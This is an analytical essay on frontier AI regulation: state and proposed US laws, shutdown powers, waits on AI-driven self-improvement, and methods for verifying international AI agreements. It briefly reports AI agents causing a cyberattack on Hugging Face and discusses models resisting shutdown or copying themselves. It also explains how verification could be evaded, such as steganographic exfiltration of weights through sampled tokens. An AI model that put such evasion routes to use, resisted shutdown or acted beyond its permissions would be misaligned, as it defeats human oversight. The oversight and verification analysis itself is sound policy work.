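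SB 53 offers a partial remedy by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That wording is broad enough to include statements about a voluntary policy, so the attorney general might have a case against a company that told the public it followed such a policy while ignoring it. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

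### Which duties affect the race

Most of the duties in the state laws only require companies to disclose what they already do or have decided to do. Publishing a framework takes staff time but doesn't delay a model. A company may publish its risk summaries on the day it releases a model, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read them, and it reports incidents only after they happen. The Illinois audit adds a check on these disclosures, but an auditor can't delay a release or a training run.

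A company's duty to follow its own framework could slow it down if the framework contains a firm rule to stop, but the penalties are far too small to make this reliable. To use invented figures, suppose a company has annual revenue of $50 billion and is racing for a prize worth $10 billion. In the two-company game, care becomes the better choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 20% of the prize, which here is $2 billion.

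| Sanction | Cost to the company | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine in California | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| Maximum EU fine (3% of turnover) | $1.5 billion | Cannot deter alone |
| One-year ban from the EU market, if the company earns 20% of its revenue there | $10 billion | More than 20% |

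The company earns $1 million, California's maximum fine for a violation, in under 11 minutes. A breach would hurt a company more than a single fine, because a court could find several violations and the publicity would also do damage. But it would take 2,000 maximum fines to reach $2 billion.

Only the EU can impose a penalty comparable to the gains from winning the race, because it can take a model off the market. Companies may doubt that the Commission would use this power against a model that many European businesses rely on. The power also works best on released models, since a company that kept its best model for its own research would have no European sales of that model to lose.

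Disclosure may still help indirectly. If companies publish their thresholds and test results, they can see whether their rivals are holding to similar standards, and legislators can see which promises are worth making compulsory. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later laws. They also say that California has yet to deal with recursive self-improvement. The other laws haven't dealt with it either, and none of these laws makes a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next one.

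## What would the proposed laws add?

Current laws mostly require AI companies to disclose what they do. Proposals from the second half of 2026 would also let officials stop a company, and some would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and in September it showed the bill still in committee. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

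California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that state officials had drawn up with the help of four outside experts. They include an emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch". Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar provision two years ago, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes them into law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

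On 30 November Dario Amodei published an early outline for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five principles, under which a company would have to

1. assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally
2. submit the model to independent tests, after which the government could block it
3. host embedded evaluators
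4. wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors
5. meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

Other members of Congress have proposed stricter measures. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Companies that refused the tests could not deploy those models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

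Any strong federal law would probably need enough votes to override a veto, because President Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who argues for stricter rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so dozens of Republicans would have to support it. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches and incident reporting might win that many Republican votes.

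The table sorts the main proposals by the power they would create.

| Power | Who would hold it | What would trigger it | How a company could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** (FRONTIER Act) | Verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | The developer's size, then a report at least every six months | By replying to the findings |
| **Block release or training** (Amodei) | The government | A failed test, or capabilities that outrun safeguards | For Congress to settle |
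| **Suspend training, release or internal use** (FRONTIER Act) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at the department, then a federal court |
| **Shut a model down** (California) | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | A court, which could suspend the order |
| **Make a company wait before using a new model for AI research** (Amodei) | The law would set the wait, and an agency could extend it | A model with significantly higher capabilities | For Congress to settle |
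| **Cap compute for automated AI research** (California) | State officials | A catastrophic risk from that research | For the legislature to settle |

### Inspecting a company

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year, on terms much like those in Illinois. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed.

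The verifier has to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, whereas the Illinois auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework. The verifier's report goes to the government and the company at the same time, and officials can demand the unredacted version.

The bill's definition of "adequate" is a weak point because, taken literally, it allows gambles that many people would refuse. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage would pass if its expected benefits were $2 trillion, because the expected damage is $1 trillion.

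Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. This lets methods improve without a new law. But the department, instead of Congress, must then decide whether an applicant's methods are adequate before licensing it, and researchers still lack good tests for some of the worst risks.

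The company would also still choose its verifier. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, as the Gujarat experiment did, and that it license them so it can remove those who lose their independence.

Both proposals would make companies report more. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident, whether or not it injures anyone. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under this definition than under California's current one. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. California's recommendations would cut the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

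### Blocking a release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It tests models that companies choose to submit and can't stop a release. An executive order that Trump signed in June also relies on voluntary reviews, Mollenkamp reports.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have established CAISI in statute. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, doesn't mention CAISI and gives its work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

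OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI run compulsory tests of the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (Khan, 2026), found that such tests might not bind anyone, because CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model. The company could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment.

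If companies submit several models at once, the deadline could pass before CAISI has tested them all. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each model, needs 20 days to test one and can test only one at a time. If companies submit four models on the same day, CAISI finishes the first on day 20, and on day 30 companies could release the other three before their tests are complete. Such a rush is plausible, since Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

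Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. In the example, 30 extra days would let it finish three of the four. She doubts that computing power would be the bottleneck, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Expert staff would be harder to get, because the companies being tested can pay them more.

A test that can't block a release still puts some pressure on a company. OpenAI's plan would make the company publish CAISI's findings and its response to them, and the company would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this combination would work for most of the framework, but neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She also accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason for its design, which is to prevent a single official from censoring what companies release to the public.

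Amodei would accept that risk. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Anthropic's June proposal compared this to how aviation regulators approve aircraft. The comparison is reasonable for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, but weaker for loss of control, because officials would have to block a model without an accepted way to tell whether it would stay under control.

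The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release. If a verifier finds a company's safeguards inadequate, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The department may write rules on when a company must correct a fault, but the bill itself stops a model only in an emergency.

### Stopping training or shutting a model down

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a model's training, release or internal use, or restrict them in part. The procedure has five steps:

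1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As in California's SB 53, that means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage. The company usually gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it, and lasts for up to 45 days.
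3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but has to obey it unless the court suspends it.

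The order also covers modified versions of the model, and later models that the company trains largely on that model's outputs. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order faces up to ten years in prison. The prison term may matter more than the fine, because in the earlier example of a company racing for a $10 billion prize, deterrence needed an expected penalty above $2 billion, which is 200 days of maximum fines.

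How quickly the Secretary could order a shutdown would depend on monitoring and reporting. An order couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI discovered its agents' role only a week after the attack ended. But an order could have kept the same models from running again until OpenAI had repaired its systems. The Secretary would have had to argue that another run could foreseeably cause $1 billion of damage, because the first had caused far less.

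California's power could be used in more situations, because a serious risk of losing control would be enough. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passes. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order.

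Companies would have to prepare for a shutdown. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says developers would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would step in only if a company could not or would not contain the danger itself. California's report acknowledges that nobody can easily disable a model already running on outside servers, so the shutdown power would work poorly against models that anyone can download.

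### Slowing self-improvement

The FRONTIER Act limits the use of AI to develop better AI only in an emergency. Amodei's waiting period would apply every time a company trained a much better model. He compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would give people time to test the new model and improve safeguards before it helped build the next one.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new frontier model, and the whole wait is added to that time. Anthropic's voluntary experiment lasts 14 days.

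| Waiting period | Length of cycle | Increase | New models per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | 1.7 |

These are upper bounds because people and older models keep working during the wait, as they do under Anthropic's 14-day rule. If the company works with the older models at a fraction r of the speed it would reach with the new one, it loses W × (1 − r) days of progress during a wait of W days.

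Even a 90-day wait would do little to slow AI that was improving gradually. At r = 0.9, the company loses 9 days and its cycle lengthens by 7.5%. If the new model would have doubled the company's speed (r = 0.5), the company loses 45 days and its cycle lengthens by 37.5%. At r = 0.2, it loses 72 days and its cycle lengthens by 60%.

The law would also have to define which models must wait. In Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei describes them as models with "significantly higher" capabilities. Suppose that means at least 10% better than the company's previous model on some index. A company could train five models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up 54% ahead without ever waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole. The index would still have to be accurate enough to detect a 10% change, and METR's wide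 margin of error for Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that this is difficult.

An agency could extend the wait, which would help if tests revealed a problem on day 85. But if it could do so repeatedly, it could in effect ban the model from research. The law should specify what evidence justifies an extension and how a company can challenge one.

Under California's recommendations, the state could instead limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but officials would have to decide which work counts as "AI research". Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a definition that included all coding would cover most of the company's engineering. Limiting the definition to fully automated experiments might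 miss most of the acceleration in AI research. The recommendations would also make companies disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, so the state could collect figures before choosing a limit.

### Incumbents and small firms

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers favour companies that can afford large legal teams. In his view, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), incumbents would write the rules and shut others out. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues the opposite in a press release, saying that tying duties to large investments leaves smaller firms free to build products.

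The thresholds protect most start-ups, which will never spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The burden would fall hardest on companies just above the thresholds. If audits and reports cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 6% of the annual AI budget of a company spending $1 billion over three years, but 0.6% for one spending $10 billion. Khan compares such duties to a tollbooth that a start-up meets as it tries to enter the frontier. The FRONTIER Act reduces the burden by requiring six-monthly assessments only of the very largest developers, and public funding for a new entrant's first audits could reduce it further.

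A waiting period might even help challengers. If the law compared each new model with the best one in the industry, the leader would have to wait but a company catching up would not.

A less obvious flaw in the bill is that the department can raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but can't lower them. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model cheaply, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

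### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before Amodei published his five principles. They rose 5% on the day of the essay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), but the price had been volatile since the listing, so the rise is weak evidence about his motives. A better reason for suspicion is that a law requiring internal risk assessments and embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic, which already has both, less than it would cost rivals that had to start from nothing.

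Other parts of Amodei's outline would hurt the company. A 90-day wait is more than six times as long as the one the company imposes on itself, and government tests could keep its best model off the market. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, whereas a company that only wanted protection would ask for compliance to shield it from liability.

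The commercial interest is a good reason to examine who writes the details. Khan worries about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement together with AI companies and rely partly on their data. She argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also have to hire people from those companies, because few others have the skills.

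She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Former company staff could stay out of decisions about their old employers. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government might test them itself instead of building a private industry of assessors.

### Floor or ceiling

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards and let states adopt stricter rules in most areas. In June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). OpenAI wants Congress to copy the best state laws and then override them. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also prefers one national standard to rules that vary by state.

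The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but the bill sets no end date. States could still protect children and consumers, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal law. The three areas don't include shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement, so California might keep those powers, though a court could find that they conflict with the federal law.

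The bill's timing is a serious problem because states could lose their powers before federal duties replaced them. Preemption would begin on the day the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange audits. Assessments of very large developers would start up to a year after the department licensed its first verifier, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. Khan had warned of this kind of gap in OpenAI's plan.

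A patchwork of state laws burdens companies, especially if states demand separate audits of the same systems. But many differences are easy to handle. A company facing reporting deadlines of 48 and 72 hours can meet both by reporting within 48. A more principled objection is that California could set rules for the whole country, although most Americans can't vote there. Congress can answer that objection by passing its own law, which is a reason to have strong federal rules before displacing state ones. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter of the bill who asks that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Ending each state duty on the day its federal equivalent starts would achieve this and still give companies a single standard.

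### Could liability do the job?

Some people would rather let victims sue than have officials approve models. One advantage of liability is that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and that case may show how well existing law works for such harms.

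Liability is too weak a safeguard against the largest harms because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $10 billion on removing the risk, although the public would gain five times that amount. Victims would also have to prove what caused the harm, perhaps years later.

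Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. The two can support each other, because audits and incident reports give victims evidence. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits but largely protects verifiers. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few auditors would take the work if a single disaster could bankrupt them, but under this rule an auditor who was merely careless would owe victims nothing, and the main penalty would be losing its licence.

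### Holding officials to account

Le Pogam's sharpest objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government might use that shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress within three days of issuing any order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

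Companies have less protection while an order is provisional. The Secretary who issues the order also decides the appeal against it, and courts can't review it until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. If a company with revenue of $50 billion a year had to withdraw all its models for 45 days, it would lose about $6 billion before a judge could consider the evidence. The bill offers no compensation if the order was a mistake. California's recommendations are better on this point, since a company could ask a court for a temporary injunction while the shutdown order was in force. Congress could add a similar right and still keep the order in effect until the judge ruled.

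Officials might also fail to act when they should. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order. An administration that opposed any slowdown could ignore the warning without explaining itself. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress written reasons for each refusal within a few days would make that harder.

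## How could one country check that another is keeping an AI agreement?

The FRONTIER Act would help American officials learn what American companies are doing, but it would do little to reassure China, which would have only the US government's word that the companies were obeying. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese law. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work, so either could break the promise with little risk of being caught.

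A limit on frontier AI would give each side more to gain by cheating. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' self-reports can't replace outside oversight. Reports between governments deserve even less trust, because a government that wants to win the race may help its companies hide what they are doing.

### What an inspector would need to know

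Different limits call for different evidence.

| What the agreement limits | Example of a rule | What an inspector needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | No run above 10²⁴ operations | How much computation went into each model, and whether anyone declared one large run as several small ones |
| Number of chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites | How many chips exist, who owns them and where they are |
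| Uses of a data centre | Run existing models but train no new ones | What the chips are doing |
| Kinds of research | No work on better training algorithms | What researchers, and the AI systems that assist them, are working on |

The rules on training runs and chips come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also require approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶.

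The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in only 18 days, so the owner of a small, legal cluster could pass the lower threshold unnoticed.

An inspector also needs a precise claim to test. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives examples, such as the claim that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the field's growth, but it points out that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

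### Why start with chips?

AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in secret, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool.

Very few companies can make AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could therefore track nearly every new AI chip from a handful of factories to its data centre, and governments could stop production in an emergency.

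Koopmanschap and Barten, of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for international agreements. They conclude that controlling new chips and monitoring declared ones are both feasible in principle. Finding chips a country has hidden is much harder, and the threat of hidden chips affects whether any agreement would last.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. It needs no new technology, but nobody has a complete registry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked mainly at sites large enough to find through public sources, so governments that could demand sales and shipping records should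 do much better.

A registry can go out of date when someone moves a chip, so officials in several countries want chips to report where they are. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains one method, in which reference servers around the world measure how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal from Singapore to Shanghai and back, about 3,800 kilometres each way, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shanghai. But a cheat can delay a reply, so a slow one leaves the chip's location uncertain.

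The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer in its place. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each of its data-centre chips, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects readings such as network delay, power use and temperature, which are signed using the certificate before they go to Nvidia. This makes location checking one of the few methods that companies are starting to use at scale. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s.

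American politicians want such checks to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism to show their location. Companies could rely on inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that an industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its decision to impose the software on customers suggests that it can meet a basic version of the requirements. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* cites unnamed sources who say congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.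 The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December.

Critics doubt that the checks would withstand a determined opponent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls them unreliable and ineffective at scale. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would take much more research. But it argues that a large smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good answer to concerns about smugglers, but a weaker one for a government, which could assign a team of engineers to the problem.

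The present system also works in only one direction, letting an American supplier watch foreign buyers. China would want to check chips inside the United States without relying on an American company for the evidence. Both countries would also worry that a full registry would show their rival how much computing power they have and which buildings to attack in a war. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) points out, knowing where a chip is doesn't let anyone switch it off. A location check also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

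### Inspectors, cameras and power meters

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would send inspectors into data centres. An inspector can count chips, check them against the registry and look for unexplained cables or equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two more practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate: installing cameras that reveal tampering, and comparing a building with the design its owner declared.

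Inspectors have used these methods in nuclear plants for decades. The methods also keep the most valuable secrets fairly safe, because a camera pointed at a rack of chips doesn't record a model's weights. But a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

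Inspectors can use a power meter to monitor a site between visits. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, so an operator that declares that many but draws 15 megawatts would have to explain the difference. The pattern of power use can also help show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. Training keeps chips busy and draws power in large, synchronised peaks, while inference usually draws less power and draws it more evenly. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial if the owner isn't trying to disguise them.

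In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that the successful experiments on recognising what chips are doing didn't involve anyone trying to fool the inspector, as an owner breaking an agreement would. They estimate that in one example, slowing training down until it resembled inference would double the time or the number of chips needed. A government might accept that, but a rule that halves the speed of cheating is still useful in a race measured in months.

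Another problem is that inspectors would probably train their classifier (a program that sorts activity into types) on their own country's chips and then use it on different chips running different models. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors briefly see some of the other side's code so that they can label real examples. This would make the classifier more accurate but expose the secrets that metering was supposed to protect. Even an accurate meter gives only coarse information, and might show that a company is training a model but not whether that model is permitted.

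### Replaying part of a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to check what a company trained without publishing the model. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of them, which is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal what they are.
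2. The company keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints (complete copies of the weights).
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs. For each snapshot, the company has to produce the training run that it came from.
4. Inspectors choose segments of that run at random. They start from the checkpoint at the beginning of a segment, repeat the training, and see whether they arrive at the checkpoint at its end.
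5. They add up the computation in the run and compare it with the limit.

The snapshots stop a company from leaving a run out of its records, because the chips used for that run would hold hashes that match nothing the company declared. Repeating the training stops the company from describing a large run as a small one or hiding what kind of training it did.

The recomputation has to run on computers that the inspectors trust to produce genuine results and that the company trusts to keep its model secret. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which a data centre verified by both sides can run such checks privately. Nobody has shown that two rival governments would accept the same data centre.

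Chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding then changes the last digits of the result. These small differences can grow over many training steps, so inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical, and a cheat can try to exploit that margin. Researchers have already devised forged records that pass simpler versions of the test. Shavit's proposal divides verification into smaller engineering and research problems, several of which still need solutions before an inspectorate could rely on it against a government.

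### How many segments to check

Inspectors don't need to repeat a whole training run. Suppose that 2% of the logged segments are false and an inspector checks 100 at random. Each check has a 98% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 150 checks it rises to about 95%. If the run has 10,000 segments of equal size, 150 checks repeat only 1.5% of the computation.

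The inspector must choose the segments after the company has handed over its records, or the company could make sure those segments were genuine. Detection also depends on the share of false segments. If 0.2% are false instead of 2%, 100 checks find one only 18% of the time, and the inspector needs about 1,500 checks to reach 95%. A company that had to falsify just a few segments, perhaps to hide a small amount of forbidden data, would be much harder to catch than one that had disguised most of a run.

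The recomputation may also give wrong results. If it identifies a false segment only 80% of the time, 150 checks give a 91% chance of detection instead of 95%. If rounding makes one honest segment in 1,000 look false, 150 checks will wrongly flag an honest company about 14% of the time. A mismatch should therefore lead to a second check before anyone makes an accusation.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing which chips to inspect. If a secret run used 1% of a country's declared chips and left a snapshot on each, reading the logs of 300 random declared chips would find at least one chip from the run about 95% of the time. But these percentages apply only to declared chips, so a country could pass all the checks and still train a forbidden model on chips it had never declared.

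### Proving which data trained a model

An agreement might also forbid certain training data, such as detailed research on making viruses more dangerous. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check for this in 2023. The developer commits to a list of its training data, and the inspector tests whether the checkpoints are what that data would have produced. One clue is that a model tends to predict text slightly better soon after training on it. If the developer claims to have used a document that it left out, this improvement will be missing.

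It is harder to prove that a developer did not use something. A small amount of extra data may barely change the weights, and the inspector doesn't know what to look for. The inspector would also need access to the training data, which companies guard closely and which may contain private information. Scher (2026) judges in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that these methods need more research before anyone could use them. Deciding what to forbid is also hard, because a rule against "better data", for example, would be too vague to check.

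In theory, cryptography could protect the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a company could prove that a particular model had produced a particular output while keeping the model secret. This currently takes far too much extra computation for frontier AI. IFP cites a series of industry-funded prizes that led to such proofs becoming 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category, and up to 150 times faster in one. Those gains are encouraging, but they came from well-defined problems much smaller than checking a frontier model.

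### Recomputing a model's answers

Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run an approved model but not to train a new one. An inspector could record the data that enters and leaves, choose some answers at random, and rerun the approved model on the same inputs. If the new answers match the recorded ones, the approved model probably produced them.

The inspector must also account for any computing power not covered by the logs. If the chips could have written 1 billion words in a day and the logs contain 600 million, the owner might have used the spare capacity for something else. A full check would therefore compare the recorded work with what the chips could do, as well as checking a sample of the answers.

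*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that many existing systems already give answers that are identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. To repeat an answer, inspectors would have to reproduce those conditions or use software that imitates the original chips. They would also see users' questions unless the checks ran in a sealed system, so privacy matters even more than in checks on training.

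A determined cheat could hide a message in the answers. Models choose among several plausible next words partly at random, and the owner could use those choices as a code. Even with checks on the random choices, the paper estimates that about 0.1 bits of hidden information could escape with each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. It considers a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

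200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that speed, someone could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days in the worst case, where the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheater controls every answer. Checking a sample of answers is therefore not enough if the agreement also depends on keeping a model inside the building. One suggested remedy is to add enough noise to a model's calculations to erase the smallest differences between chips, which would leave less room for a hidden code.

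### Watching or limiting the network

A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Answering users' questions requires much less data to pass between groups of chips. An agreement could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips and limit the data passing between them.

In an example with invented figures, a model has 1 trillion weights, and after each training step every group of chips must send its changes to the others, using 2 bytes per weight. Sending those 2 terabytes over a link limited to 1 gigabit a second would take about 4.4 hours, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 51 years. But a group of 1,000 chips generating text at 2,000 tokens a second each, with 4 bytes per token, would send out only 64 megabits a second, well within the limit.

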